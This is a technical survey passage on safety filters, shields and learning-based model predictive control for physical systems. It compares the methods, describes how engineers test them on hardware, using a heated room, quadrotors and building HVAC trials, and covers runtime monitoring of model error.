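In *shielding*, a supervisor overrides the policy whenever its proposal would lead to unsafe behaviour. *Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning with Viability-Based Action Shielding for Hypersonic Longitudinal Flight* (2026) uses a grid over altitude, speed, flight-path angle and mass. The policy has 20 possible inputs, which combine five angles of attack with four throttle settings. Before training, a program repeatedly removes grid states from which no sequence of safe inputs reaches the goal. The policy may then choose only inputs that break no limit and lead to a remaining grid state. The grid has about 10,000 states, or ten values per variable on average. Each grid state therefore represents a wide range of real conditions, and the protection depends on how similarly the aircraft behaves across them.

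In *model predictive shielding*, as Schoellig and colleagues describe it, the program simulates the proposed input followed by a fixed backup policy. If the simulated run stays safe, the machine applies the proposal, and otherwise it applies the backup policy's input. This requires no grid or optimisation, but the interventions are larger. With u = −0.8x as the backup policy, the shield replaces a proposal of 2 at x = 1.5 with −1.2, so the machine starts cooling when the policy proposed storing heat. If the policy proposes 2 at every step, a predictive filter holds the sunlit room at 1.95 degrees, while the shield makes the temperature swing between about 0.6 and 1.7.

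Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux (2025), in *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning*, criticise existing shields because many replace an unsafe input with a random safe one or a fixed fallback controller, without considering how the replacement affects later performance. Their shield simulates the safe options and uses the results to update the policy's estimates of future reward, so it can choose a replacement that still serves the task. It works only for systems with discrete states and inputs.

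The *Simplex architecture* also replaces the whole input. It has a complex controller, a simple trusted one and a switch. When the system reaches the edge of the region where the trusted controller is known to work, the switch transfers control to it, usually until the system is well inside the region again. Engineers only have to verify the trusted controller and the switch. The region may be small, though, because a simple controller cannot recover from every state that a better one could.

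| Method | Work before operation | Work at each step | Restriction on the policy | System size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hamilton-Jacobi reachability | Very high, on a grid | Looking up a value | Close to the least possible | A few state variables |
| Control barrier function | Finding a valid function | One small optimisation | Depends on the function, usually more than necessary | Larger, if a function can be found |
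| Predictive safety filter | A small terminal set and margins | Optimising a whole plan | Falls as the horizon grows | Large, if the solver is fast enough |
| Model predictive shielding | A backup policy | Simulating one run | Replaces the input completely | Large |
| Simplex | A trusted controller and its region | Checking whether to switch | Replaces the input, often for many steps | Large |

The computation needed to optimise at each step varies a lot. For linear models with linear limits, both the predictive filter and many barrier filters are quadratic programs, which standard software solves quickly and reliably. For nonlinear models, the predictive filter becomes a non-convex problem over the whole horizon, and the solver may fail to find a plan even when one exists.

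### Which model should the filter use?

All these methods need to predict what an input will do. One group of researchers uses a physical model with a fixed error bound, and another uses models learned from data, with estimates of their uncertainty. Some recent filters have no explicit model.

A bound learned in one kind of weather can fail in another, as in the earlier room examples. Suppose data from cloudy days put the error between −0.12 and −0.08. At x = 1.5, a filter with this bound would allow an input of 1.46 instead of 0.9. If the sun then came out, the room would reach 2.23 degrees.

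Wabersich and colleagues build their filter from a linear model, obtained by standard system identification, and a set that contains every model error with a chosen probability. The filter also accounts for additional random noise, which may be unbounded. For a nonlinear system, finding the error set requires searching for the largest error over all states and inputs, which they suggest approximating on a grid.

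They guarantee that the state meets its limits with at least a chosen probability at each step. If that probability is 99 per cent and the room's controller acts every ten minutes, the guarantee allows an average of 1.4 violations a day. Wabersich and Zeilinger define safety more strictly, as a minimum probability that no violation ever occurs. Comparing two filters with "99 per cent safety" therefore requires knowing which definition each one uses.

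Learned models help because many machines have no useful linear model. In 2018 Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues used the ellipsoid method described earlier to plan with a Gaussian process. Such methods often bound the growth of errors with a Lipschitz constant, and Wabersich and Zeilinger object that the resulting sets can become prohibitively large. In their own filter, the model may be a Gaussian process or a neural network, but the designer fixes the allowance for errors in advance and the optimiser has to find a plan that stays within it. They demonstrated the filter on a simulated pendulum that had to swing up without overshooting the top. The filter started with a little data from around the bottom.

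Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, go further and learn the filter as well. Their method, Dyna-SAuR, starts with a set of recorded data and a definition of failure, such as a fall. It then repeats these steps:

1. Train several neural networks to predict the next state, and treat their predictions as reliable where the networks agree closely enough.
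2. Train a filter in simulation on these networks, so that it avoids both failures and unreliable predictions.
3. Train the control policy with the filter switched on, partly in the real environment, and add the new data to the records.

As the data grow, the networks agree in more places and the filter becomes less restrictive.

The filter is itself a policy. In each state, it outputs a boundary between permitted and forbidden inputs, and a small calculation then finds the permitted input nearest to the proposed one. With a single input scaled to lie between −1 and 1, a filter output of −0.275 means that the input may be at most 0.45, which is u = 0.9 in the room example. Outputs near zero permit almost every input, while outputs near −1 or 1 forbid almost every input. A small penalty on outputs far from zero during training keeps the filter from forbidding more than necessary.

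The filter earns a reward of 1 for each step that is safe and reliably predicted, and a large penalty that ends the run otherwise. From the expected total Q, Eisele and colleagues derive a lower bound on the average number of steps before the system fails or leaves the reliable region:

log_γ((1 − Q(1 − γ))/2)

where γ is the discount per step. With γ = 0.99, the highest possible Q is 100. A Q of 90 gives about 300 steps and a Q of 99 about 530. The bound is exact mathematics, but the program has to estimate Q with another neural network.

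Dyna-SAuR was tested on a cart-and-pole system with four state variables and on a simulated two-legged walker with 17 state variables and six inputs. Over ten training runs per task, it had at least a hundred times fewer failures than the three methods it was compared with, and no cart-and-pole run had more than one failure. Among the methods with a safety mechanism, it achieved the best control on the cart-and-pole task and equalled the best on the walker. An otherwise similar method without a safety mechanism earned more reward on both tasks.

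This is strong evidence that a learned filter can prevent most failures in systems too large for a grid, but the filter does not provide the kind of guarantee that the physical check does. Eisele and colleagues acknowledge that safety carries over to the real environment only to the extent that the learned model is accurate wherever its estimated uncertainty is low. As the section on data trust regions explained, several networks can make the same wrong prediction. The filter also covers only a finite horizon, because the noise may be unbounded, and a straight boundary between permitted and forbidden inputs is exact only if the inputs enter the dynamics linearly. On the walker, performance stopped improving after the early rounds, which the researchers attribute to the difficulty of extending the reliable region in many dimensions.

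Filters without an explicit model learn directly how dangerous each input is. *FAITH* (2026) trains a *safety critic*, a network that estimates how safe it is to apply a given input in a given state. The method keeps old records of unsafe and nearly unsafe behaviour so that the critic doesn't forget them when the policy improves. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) uses a safety critic in place of a barrier function. Its filter takes a fixed number of small steps from the proposed input to look for a nearby input that the critic rates as safe. If it finds none, it applies a learned fallback policy.

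These filters can handle complicated robots, but the critic has to learn from examples which actions are dangerous. In the room, it could learn that full heating at 1.8 degrees is unsafe only from records of similar events or by generalising from milder cases. Engineers therefore need a simulator or a machine that can fail without much damage. A critic also lacks a quantity like W that they could compare with measurements.

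Another approach uses reversibility as a substitute for unknown safety limits. *Safety Assessment in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) assumes that a system cannot escape an unsafe state, as when an aircraft has run out of fuel. Under this assumption, a new state is safe if the system can reach it from a known safe state and then return, and MPC can check whether such a return is possible. But the assumption fails for the room, which can break its limit by reaching 2.2 degrees and then cool down again.

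*Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) starts with a small set of states that already has a certified controller. It then trains a backup policy to reach this set from as many other states as possible, and allows only inputs after which the backup policy could still reach it. If the model that predicts the backup run is correct, a badly trained backup policy makes the permitted region smaller but not unsafe. The learned part then affects only performance, as in learning-based MPC.

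A physical model is the better choice for the filter if it has a defensible bound that leaves a usable safe set, because engineers can test and review the bound separately. The room and many industrial processes meet this condition. A walker doesn't, because its impacts would make the bound for a linear model so large that no safe set remained. In such cases a learned filter is much better than none, but engineers have to support the safety claim with measured failure rates rather than a proof.

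### Training with the filter switched on

Engineers can train a policy without restrictions in simulation and add the filter afterwards. This leaves the learning algorithm unchanged, and one policy can work with several filters. But the policy may learn to rely on inputs that the filter later forbids. For example, a room controller trained without a filter might store heat by heating at full power up to 1.9 degrees. The filter makes the room warm more slowly near the limit, so a schedule that depends on fast heating no longer works.

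If the filter is active during training, the policy can adapt to its effects and can explore on the real machine. *SAFTER* (2026) cites two earlier studies in which filtering during training helped policies account for the interventions and learn from less data. *Turning Safety into Competence* uses the same filter in training and operation, so that the policy learns to avoid unnecessary overrides.

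The filter also removes information that the learning algorithm could use. At x = 1.5, proposals of 1, 1.5 and 2 all become 0.9 and earn the same reward, so training doesn't favor any of them over the others. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) call this *action aliasing* in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*. The trained policy may keep proposing 2 indefinitely. This does no harm while the filter works, but if somebody switches it off, the room goes to 2.5 degrees in the sunshine.

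Markgraf and colleagues compare two ways of including the filter in training. The first treats the filter as part of the environment, so when the policy proposes 2, the room responds as it would to an input of 0.9. The second treats the filter as part of the policy, so the training program calculates how a small change in the proposal would change the applied input. At a proposal of 2, the applied input would not change, so the calculation gives no direction for adjusting the policy. In the first approach, the program has to estimate the reward for each proposal from data. A perfect estimate would also be flat around 2, but errors in the estimate usually leave some slope, which can be enough to keep the policy changing.

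The effect of this choice depended on the training algorithm in four simulated tasks: balancing a pendulum, stabilising a quadcopter, steering around obstacles, and heating a building cheaply while keeping it comfortable. With an algorithm whose policy always gives the same input in the same state, treating the filter as part of the policy was clearly worse on every task except the pendulum, and several runs never converged. With another algorithm, which chooses inputs at random and estimates only the value of each state, the two approaches are mathematically equivalent and gave the same results.

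The usual remedy is to subtract a penalty proportional to the size of the correction from the reward. With a weight of 1, the penalty at x = 1.5 is 1.1 for a proposal of 2 and 0.1 for a proposal of 1, so the policy learns to make proposals that need less correction. When the filter is part of the policy, engineers can instead add the squared correction to the quantity that training minimises. This pushes proposals back to the edge of the permitted range, but no further. Markgraf and colleagues therefore propose a *penalty critic*, which estimates all future corrections and can also move the policy away from the edge.

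The penalty critic did better at balancing and heating, where good inputs often lie well inside the permitted range, while the direct penalty did better at steering around obstacles, where the shortest path runs along the edge. With the better of the two on each task, the filter inside the policy performed at least as well as the filter in the environment with a penalty, but training took 3 to 12 times as long. These comparisons use the best of four penalty weights for each method, and an engineer wouldn't know the best weight in advance. On the pendulum, a large penalty made the filter in the environment perform much worse.

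*FAITH* adds no safety term to the task reward, so that safety does not compete with performance in the same objective. Markgraf and colleagues found that penalties clearly improved learning on the pendulum and the quadcopter, even with the randomised policy, which counts against making this a general rule. On the obstacle task, however, every remedy made the randomised policy slightly worse, which supports leaving the penalty out there. It is reasonable to train first without a penalty and add a small one if the number of corrections doesn't fall.

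*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) discourages reliance on the safe controller in another way. Its method uses a cautious policy, trained on old data or in simulation, that takes over when the new policy might become unsafe. During learning, each takeover is counted as the end of the run, so the new policy loses the reward it could still have earned. The new policy therefore learns to avoid takeovers whenever it can do better safely. The paper proves that the constraints hold with high probability throughout learning, under regularity assumptions on the system.

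A filter also affects the data used to train the learned model. At x = 1.5, the policy proposes a heating input of 2, the filter applies 0.9 and the sunlit room reaches 1.95. If the engineers recorded only the proposed input, the learned model would estimate that one unit of heating warms the room by about 0.23 degrees instead of 0.5. They should record both inputs, because the model must be trained on the applied one and the difference between them shows how much the policy depends on the filter. Engineers can also run the finished policy in simulation without the filter and count the violations. If there are many, any fault in the filter would immediately cause a fault in the machine.

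### Networks that imitate MPC

When MPC is safe but too slow, engineers can train a neural network to imitate it. They solve the MPC problem offline for many states, record the chosen inputs, and fit the network to these examples. The trained network needs only a few multiplications per decision. However, generating the examples can take a lot of computation, as in the reactor study discussed earlier.

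The network's control inputs differ slightly from those of MPC, and near a limit this can cause a violation. *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning* (2026) lists two established solutions. One is to design the MPC with extra margin and then test the network statistically. If the network's heating input is always within 0.1 of the MPC's, it adds an error of at most 0.05 degrees per step, so the engineers design the MPC for a bound of 0.25 degrees instead of 0.2. They then run the network from randomly chosen starting states. If all of 459 runs stay safe, they can be 99 per cent confident that fewer than 1 per cent of such starts lead to a violation. This holds only for starting states drawn in the same way as in the test.

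The other solution is to project or constrain the network's output, which amounts to adding a filter. *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning* itself alternates between training steps that improve task performance and steps that correct unsafe outputs. According to its theory, the network's outputs eventually become safe on the training states. A machine will also visit other states, so the network's outputs still need to be checked during operation.

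A predictive filter could check the network's actions, but it brings back the optimisation that the network was meant to avoid. A faster method is to train the network to output a whole plan instead of a single input. The controller simulates this plan on the physical model and checks that it meets the tightened limits and ends in the invariant set. This takes one simulation per decision, whereas a sampling optimiser may need hundreds. If the plan passes, the controller applies its first input and stores the rest. If it fails, the controller continues with the previous safe plan and adds one last input from the invariant set's policy, as in the recursive feasibility proof.

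Suppose the room is at x = 1.5 and the network's plan starts with u = 1. The physical model predicts 1.85 degrees, above the limit of 1.8, so the controller rejects the plan. The previous plan, corrected by feedback, has two inputs left, 0.6 and 0.3. For these, the model predicts 1.65 and 1.64 degrees, within the limits of 1.8 and 1.7, so the controller applies 0.6. Safety doesn't depend on why the network's plan was wrong or how often its plans are wrong.

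Frequent rejections reduce performance. If the network fails the check many times in a row, the stored plan runs out and the controller falls back on the invariant set's simple policy. In the room, it then stops storing heat and returns to u = −0.8x. Rejections near a limit reduce performance especially when the best performance is found there, so the training examples should include many states near such limits. If the engineers later enlarge W and a safe plan still exists under the new margins, they can use those margins in the check immediately, but the old network will fail more often until they retrain it.

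## Testing the safeguards on real equipment

The safety proofs assume that the physical model's error stays within W, that the controller measures the state correctly and that the solver finishes in time. Only tests can show whether a particular machine meets these assumptions, but a failed test may destroy a fast machine, so engineers begin with tests that can't do any damage.

### One hidden fault in four tests

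Suppose the room's heater responds one step late and the engineers don't know it. The controller stores as much heat as the physical check allows, with W at 0.2, and the sun adds 0.15 degrees per step.

The first test is a simulation. If the simulator uses the design equation plus 0.15, the room stops at 1.95 degrees and the controller passes, because the simulator and the controller share a mistake. A useful simulator includes the ways real equipment might differ from the design model, such as delays, worn parts, noisy sensors and the curves that the engineers replaced with straight lines. With a delay of one step, the controller commands full heating twice before the thermometer registers any of it. The room goes to 0.15, then 1.29, then 2.31 degrees, which is past the limit.

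Next, the engineers compute the physical model's error at every step in recorded data and run the new controller on the recorded states to check which inputs it chooses and how long the solver takes. These checks find faulty readings, missing values and states for which the solver has no plan. But they can miss the heater's delay, which adds half a degree of error for each unit of change in the input from the previous step. If the old thermostat never changed its input by more than 0.1 per step, the largest error in the records is 0.15 + 0.05 = 0.2, which is within the bound. The records also can't show how the room's temperature would have responded to inputs that were never applied.

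The third test uses the real heater with narrow limits. The engineers tell the controller that the room must stay within one degree of its target, although the real limit is two. At the second step the room is 1.09 degrees from its target, which no error within W could have caused, so they have found the fault and should stop. Even if they let the test continue, the difference peaks at 1.79 degrees, still within the real limit. For a small car, the narrow limit can be a line on the floor a metre in front of the wall.

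The engineers test wider limits last because some errors appear only outside the narrower ones. A quadrotor (a small helicopter with four propellers) behaves differently close to the ground, where its own downwash disturbs it. Even many flights that stay two metres up can't reveal this *ground effect*. After each stage, the engineers widen the limits only if the observed errors fit within W with some margin. If they change the model or the software, they go back to the simulator.

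### Energy savings in a room and a seven-floor building

Aswani and colleagues tried learning-based MPC in Berkeley on one room's air conditioner, a large building's ventilation, and a quadrotor.

In *Reducing Transient and Steady State Electricity Consumption in HVAC*, Aswani, Master and colleagues (2012) tested their controller in a computer laboratory that students used daily. They compared it with a thermostat that switches the air conditioner fully on or off. The new controller took into account the heat from people and equipment, and the electricity that the air conditioner draws both just after switching on and during steady running. It saved up to 30 per cent of the energy on warm days and up to 70 per cent on cooler days. Because less cooling is needed on cooler days, the higher percentage does not necessarily mean that more electricity was saved.

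Two controllers can't run the same room on the same day, so the researchers compared the new controller's measured energy use with simulations of the old one under identical weather and occupancy. The calculated saving depends on how accurate the simulations are. If the new controller uses 70 units and the old one would have used 100, the saving is 30 per cent, but a simulation that puts the old one at 110 gives 36 per cent. *Field demonstration of predictive heating control for an all-electric house* (2024) lists earlier home trials with measured and simulated baselines. A 152-day trial in four Danish houses saved 9 per cent against a measured baseline, and a 10-day trial in one American house saved 18 to 30 per cent against a simulated one. The houses and equipment also differed, so the baselines may not explain the gap.

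The building trial, in Sutardja Dai Hall, is the better documented of the two. The hall has about 13,000 square metres of floor space, with seven floors of offices, classrooms and a coffee shop beside a laboratory for making microchips and similar devices. In *Energy-Efficient Building HVAC Control Using Hybrid System LBMPC* (2012), Aswani, Master and colleagues let the controller choose only the temperature of the air supplied to the seven floors. It could not change the settings of the chiller, which the laboratory also used.

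The controller was also limited to three supply temperatures, 52, 58 or 64 degrees Fahrenheit (11, 14 or 18 degrees Celsius), and could change its choice at most once an hour because frequent large changes can damage the equipment. The researchers had tried each temperature for two hours in a single overnight experiment. This works as a data trust region for the input, since the controller can never choose a supply temperature that nobody has tested, though a two-hour test at night is weak evidence of how the equipment would behave on a busy afternoon. With three choices in each of the next four hours, there are 3⁴ = 81 plans, and a desktop computer compared them all in under a second on average.

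The learned part was a simple correction. Every 15 minutes the controller compared the measured temperature in each zone with the temperature it had predicted and assumed that the difference would continue, much as the controller of the sunlit room would add 0.15. The building's controller made similar corrections to its predictions of the air flow and reheating in each zone.

Before the controller ran any equipment, the researchers had it compute its choices without applying them. They checked whether those choices looked sensible, adjusted the weights in the cost function, and repeated this until satisfied. This kind of *shadow operation* is a step between recorded data and the first live test that takes little effort. It runs the software with live sensors and real timing while the old controller still operates the equipment.

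The new controller then ran the building for 8 days, including weekends, and the researchers compared these with 22 days under the manufacturer's controller, which kept the supply temperature constant. In *Quantitative Methods for Comparing Different HVAC Control Schemes*, Aswani, Master and colleagues also tested a simple schedule that turned off the heating at night and matched the supply temperature to the air outside.

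| Controller | Energy saved per day, against the manufacturer's controller | Comfort |
|---|---|---|
| Simple schedule | 1.16 MWh (p = 0.08) | Much worse in cold weather, slightly better in mild weather |
| Learning-based MPC | 1.53 MWh (p = 0.002) | No significant difference |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the two controllers really used the same energy. For learning-based MPC, the 95 per cent confidence interval is 1.02 to 2.07 MWh per day.

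To allow for the weather, the researchers drew a smooth curve of hourly energy use against outside temperature for each controller and compared the curves. They calculated the uncertainty by resampling blocks of consecutive hours, because neighbouring hours resemble each other and so aren't independent measurements. The averages give equal weight to every outside temperature, so the saving over a year of real Berkeley weather could differ.

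The meter also covered the laboratory's ventilation and cooling. The plotted readings lie roughly between 1.4 and 2.2 MWh per hour, so the saving was about 3 to 5 per cent of the metered total. Detecting a difference that small requires this kind of statistics. The choice of what to measure also matters, because an estimate based only on air temperatures, without the fans, would have put the simple schedule's energy use at almost zero.

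The schedule's result makes the case for learning somewhat weaker than the headline figure suggests. The schedule's estimated saving was three quarters as large as that from learning, although the uncertainty was too great to rule out zero, and it left rooms cold. Nobody tested whether the 0.37 MWh difference between the two was statistically significant.

This is good evidence that the method saves energy in one building, but almost no evidence about the safety check. The printed optimisation problem requires the physical model's predictions to stay between 66 and 78 degrees Fahrenheit in every zone. It includes neither constraint tightening nor an invariant set at the end of the plan, so the earlier proof doesn't cover it. The comfort measure adds up how far the zones strayed more than one degree from their targets and averages over zones, which could hide one zone that broke its limit.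 Neither paper counts such violations. The building also had ordinary controllers in every zone, which kept adjusting air flow and reheating the air whatever supply temperature the learned controller chose. They made mistakes less harmful, but they also make it impossible to credit MPC with the absence of trouble. The papers describe no automatic return to the constant supply temperature, which would have been the natural fallback.

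More recent building trials also combine physics with learning. *Machine learning-enhanced MPC for demand flexibility in small commercial buildings* pairs a physics-based thermal model with learned forecasts of unmeasured disturbances, such as heat from people and equipment. *Comparative Field Deployment of Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (2025) tested both methods on home heating and cooling. It lists keeping online learning sound in a live environment as one of the difficulties, and describes reinforcement learning as promising but not yet ready for wide use in homes.

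### A learned model made wrong on purpose

In *Learning-based model predictive control on a quadrotor*, Bouffard, Aswani and Tomlin (2012) ran the controller in real time on the aircraft's own computer. The compressor controller could not have run this way. During flight, an *extended Kalman filter*, a program that revises its estimates after every measurement, updated the linear correction. The quadrotor experiments include the only trial designed to test the separation between the two models.

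With the Kalman filter working properly, the quadrotor settled faster and overshot less after a change of target than it did with linear MPC. It also coped with the ground effect and caught ping-pong balls that a person threw to it. The researchers then deliberately made the filter unstable, so that it learned the wrong coefficients. Aswani and colleagues report that the controller still prevented crashes into the ground.

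Energy savings don't show whether the physical check protects the machine from a bad learned model. When the learned model is good, the controller is unlikely to approach a limit, and the check may never change an input, as in the sunlit room. So a building could save energy for years even if the check contained a programming error.

Engineers can test the check by corrupting the learned model so that it pushes the controller towards the limit and the check has to intervene. If the check is faulty, the machine exceeds the limit, which reveals the fault.

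The evidence from the quadrotor is still limited. Aswani and colleagues don't report how many flights they made with the corrupted filter, or how often the quadrotor crashed with the same filter and no physical check, so we can't tell how many of the flights would have crashed without the check. Engineers who repeat the test should make this comparison in simulation, or with a virtual floor well above the real one.

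An unstable filter may produce model errors in all directions, many of them harmless, but engineers can deliberately choose worse ones. In the room, the earlier correction of −3 tests only the upper limit. A correction of +3 makes the room seem far too warm, so the controller cools as hard as it can and stops at −1.65, which is 0.35 degrees from the lower limit. That margin remains only because the sun warms the room. To test the lower limit, the engineers have to repeat the test on a night when the room loses more heat than the physical model predicts. They should also try values that no sensible model would produce, such as missing numbers or a correction that stays frozen for an hour.

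Corrupting the learned model doesn't test the bound W, because it leaves the real machine unchanged and the physical model exactly as accurate as before. To test W, the engineers have to change the machine or its surroundings, for example by hanging a weight under the quadrotor or opening a window.

*Simultaneous System Identification and Model Predictive Control with No Dynamic Regret* (2024) shows how to change a robot's surroundings abruptly during a test. A quadrotor that learned during flight followed a circle that passed over a raised foam mat, so the ground effect appeared and vanished within each lap. In a further test, the researchers added wind. A correction learned over the mat is wrong as soon as the quadrotor leaves it, and the physical model's error jumps at the same moment. For a controller with a stated bound W, engineers should look for errors larger than W at the edge of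 the mat.

### Sensor noise on real aircraft

In *Robust Adaptive Model Predictive Control of Quadrotors*, Didier, Parsi and colleagues (2021) flew a quadrotor using a type of robust adaptive controller that had existed only in theory. They had to modify the controller first, and they name two practical difficulties.

One approach was to compute *contractive sets*. A set is contractive if the controller moves every state in it into a smaller copy of the set in one step. With u = −0.8x and no disturbance, the room's range shrinks from between −2 and 2 to between −1 and 1. But a quadrotor has many more state variables, so the shapes of the sets become complicated.

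The other was measurement noise, which many proofs leave out. Suppose the room is at 1.8 degrees but the thermometer shows 1.75. A check with a bound of 0.2 then allows an input of 0.45, and the worst error takes the room to 2.045, which is over the limit even though the physical model and its bound were both correct. With the larger bound of 0.25, which includes the thermometer's error, the check would have allowed an input of 0.35 and the room would have reached no higher than 1.995.

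Changes made to get a controller working on hardware can invalidate its proof. Engineers should recheck the proof's assumptions after such a change, because the original theorem was proved for the earlier version of the controller.

### Testing a filter with bad proposals

Engineers can test a safety filter by giving it a bad policy, the equivalent of corrupting a learned model. A miniature race car suits this test because its collisions do little damage. Suppose the car drives at 2 metres per second and can brake at 4 metres per second squared, so it needs half a metre to stop. The engineers replace the trained policy with one that always proposes full throttle, and point the car at a virtual wall. The filter should pass the proposals through unchanged at first, then brake before the distance to the wall falls below half a metre plus the margin for error. Engineers can also test the filter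 with random steering, full steering lock at top speed, and the inputs of an early, half-trained policy.

A second series of tests keeps a good policy but reduces the grip. If dust lowers the braking to 3 metres per second squared, the stopping distance rises to 67 centimetres, and a filter with less than 17 centimetres of margin lets the car hit the wall. Engineers need both series because a filter that handles any proposal on a clean track can still fail on a dusty one.

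The fallback needs its own tests. Testers should stop the solver during a run, disconnect a sensor, and restart the computer. They should do each of these when the car is near a limit, because almost any fallback will pass if the car is standing still in the middle of the track.

### What to measure

Engineers should count violations, but a count of zero is weak evidence by itself, because a run in which the system never came near a limit gives the same count as one in which the check worked perfectly. (The next section covers how many runs without a violation it takes to support a claim about probability.) Engineers should therefore also record the *closest approach* to each limit. In the room with the corrupted model, it was 0.05 degrees at the upper limit, which is the error bound of 0.2 minus the actual error of 0.15. If the closest approach had been 0.01, the error would have reached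 0.19, and a bound of 0.2 would look risky.

For a safety claim, the relevant number is the smallest gap between the robot and an obstacle in any run, and average errors can't replace it. *Real-time Neural-MPC* (2022) reports flights over a table with only about two centimetres between the table and the lowest part of the quadrotor. Adding a map of the height below to the neural network's inputs reduced the vertical tracking error near the table by 72 per cent over eight passes. This clearly improved performance, but a quadrotor that is usually accurate to two millimetres still hits the table if it once drops by two centimetres.

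Engineers also need to know how often the safeguard intervenes and by how much. For a filter, they compare each proposed input with the applied one. Learning-based MPC has no separate proposal, so they solve each recorded step again without the physical limits and compare the two answers. In the room with a correction of −3, the controller without limits would have chosen 2 at each of the first four steps. The physical limits changed the last three of these inputs, by 0.47, 1.91 and 1.91. A test with no interventions has not tested the safeguard. In normal operation, frequent large interventions suggest that the policy or the learned model is poor, or that the bound is too cautious.

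The worst-case solve time matters, even when the average is low. If 999 decisions take 5 milliseconds and one takes 200, the average is 5.2 milliseconds, but a quadrotor descending at one metre per second drops 20 centimetres during the slow one. Slow decisions may well cluster near the limits, where more of the constraints affect the answer, so engineers should time the solver there and on the computer that will do the job. *Practical Comparison of Optimization Algorithms for Learning-Based MPC with Linear Models* (Zhang, Aswani and colleagues, 2014) compared several solvers in simulation and on board a flying quadrotor. Solve time was not a concern in the Berkeley building, where a decision took about a second and the next was due 15 minutes later.

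A learned controller should be compared with a conventional one that has the same limits, the same sensors and as much tuning effort. Beating a badly adjusted thermostat may only show that the thermostat needed adjusting. Schoellig and colleagues describe *Bayesian optimisation*, which can tune a conventional controller directly on the hardware in a few runs. It fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses that model to choose the next settings to try. If the learned controller performs no better than a conventional one tuned this way, the engineers don't need the learned model or the work required to make it safe.

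The controllers being compared must also use the same settings. Aswani and colleagues give the example of a new controller that is identical to the old one except that it switches off at night. It saves a lot of energy, but only because its comfort settings are different, and any controller could save energy that way. Aswani and colleagues also warn against repeating a significance test each time new data arrive, because each repetition adds another chance of a false positive. Engineers should set the length of the trial beforehand or use a statistical method designed for repeated testing.

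In a building, it also helps to switch between the two controllers in random order every few days, so that a warm spell or a holiday doesn't fall entirely on one of them. The walls stay warm or cool for a while after each switch, so the first hours should not count towards either controller.

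## Monitoring the controller in use and judging its safety claim

A controller that passed all its tests can become unsafe as the machine and its surroundings change, even if its software stays the same. Engineers can detect many of these changes from data the controller already handles at every step, namely the measured state, the applied input and the next state.

### What to watch

The most important quantity to monitor is the physical model's error, which for the room is x_next − 0.9x − 0.5u. A program should compute it after every step and compare it with W. Unless a sensor is faulty, a value outside W means the safety proof doesn't cover the present conditions, even if the room is far from its limits.

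The controller should then hand over to the backup controller, which usually tolerates larger errors. The rule u = −0.8x keeps the room within its limits for errors of up to 1.0 degrees, five times the assumed bound. While the backup runs the room, the engineers look for the cause, then refit the physical model or widen W. They shouldn't widen W while the main controller is running, because its stored plan may not meet the larger margins. Retraining the learned model would not restore the guarantee, since the safety check doesn't use that model.

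| What to watch | Example in the room | Immediate response | Lasting response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical model's error | 0.26 degrees when W is 0.2 | Hand over to the backup controller | Refit the physical model or widen W |
| Distance from the training data | Inputs of 2 when the records stop at 1 | Narrow the input limits to the recorded range, if a safe plan remains | Collect data and retrain |
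| Failed or late solves | No plan before the next step | Apply the stored plan | Shorten the horizon or speed up the solver |
| Intervention rate | The filter changes 20 per cent of inputs, up from 4 | Carry on if the errors are within W | Find the cause and retrain the policy |

If a physical model checks safety, operating outside the range of the training data mainly puts performance at risk. With a learned filter such as Dyna-SAuR's, it puts safety at risk, and the backup controller should take over.

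If the solver finishes late, it does little harm as long as the controller has a stored plan. A ten-step plan covers nine missed decisions in a row before the backup has to take over. But if the solver reports that no safe plan exists, the engineers should investigate. The recursive feasibility proof guarantees a plan at every step, so either the solver has made a numerical mistake, the code differs from the controller described in the theorem, or one of the theorem's assumptions has failed.

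The intervention rate can also be too low. If a filter that used to change 4 per cent of inputs suddenly changes none, somebody may have disconnected it. Engineers can check by sending a dangerous input to the filter in a copy of the software and seeing whether the filter changes it.

Merging these signals into one alarm can make it less accurate than using prediction error alone. *Can Predicted Dynamics Exist in the Physical World?* (Barak Or, 2026) tested a merged alarm on recordings of a robot pushing task. The test set contained 700 unaltered recordings and 5,250 with artificial changes to either the positions or the commands. A good alarm gives altered recordings higher scores. The error of a learned prediction model ranked an altered recording above an unaltered one 98.2 per cent of the time, compared with 95.7 per cent for a score that took the largest of three signals and 82.8 per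 cent for disagreement between several models. The paper recommends triggering the alarm on one signal and logging the rest. However, the test favoured prediction error, because changing only the positions or only the commands creates exactly the mismatch that prediction error measures.

The alarm threshold in that study was a level that about 5 per cent of normal recordings exceed. At one decision every ten minutes, a 5 per cent false alarm rate would mean about seven false alarms a day, and people soon ignore an alarm that is wrong that often. An alarm set at W gives no false alarms as long as W is correct. Engineers can add an earlier warning at, say, 0.18 degrees, which leads to an inspection instead of a handover.

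### How the bound can fail while the learned model stays the same

Brake wear can lengthen the car's stopping distance without triggering a warning. The car from the first section stops in 40 metres when it slows at 5 metres per second squared, but needs 50 metres if worn brakes slow it at only 4. The physical model's error stays small as long as the car brakes gently, so the monitor may give no warning until the first emergency stop. A regular hard-braking test on an empty road would reveal the wear.

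*A changed load.* Suppose the heated room is full of books, and the tenant moves them out. The room now stores a fifth less heat, so every influence on its temperature has 1.25 times the effect:

x_next = 0.875x + 0.625u + 1.25g

At the target, with the sun shining and u = −0.3, the next temperature is still on target and the physical model's error remains 0.15, so the monitor detects nothing. If the controller later stores heat and the room is 1.5 degrees above target, the physical check allows an input of 0.9 and the room reaches 2.06 degrees above target. The error is then 0.26, so the alarm comes at the same moment as the violation. One step of full heating from the target would have revealed the change safely, because the room would have reached 1.44 degrees above target when the physical model predicted 1.

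A learned model that adapts during operation makes this fault harder to notice. It corrects its own predictions for the empty room, so the occupants stay comfortable even though the physical check still uses the old numbers.

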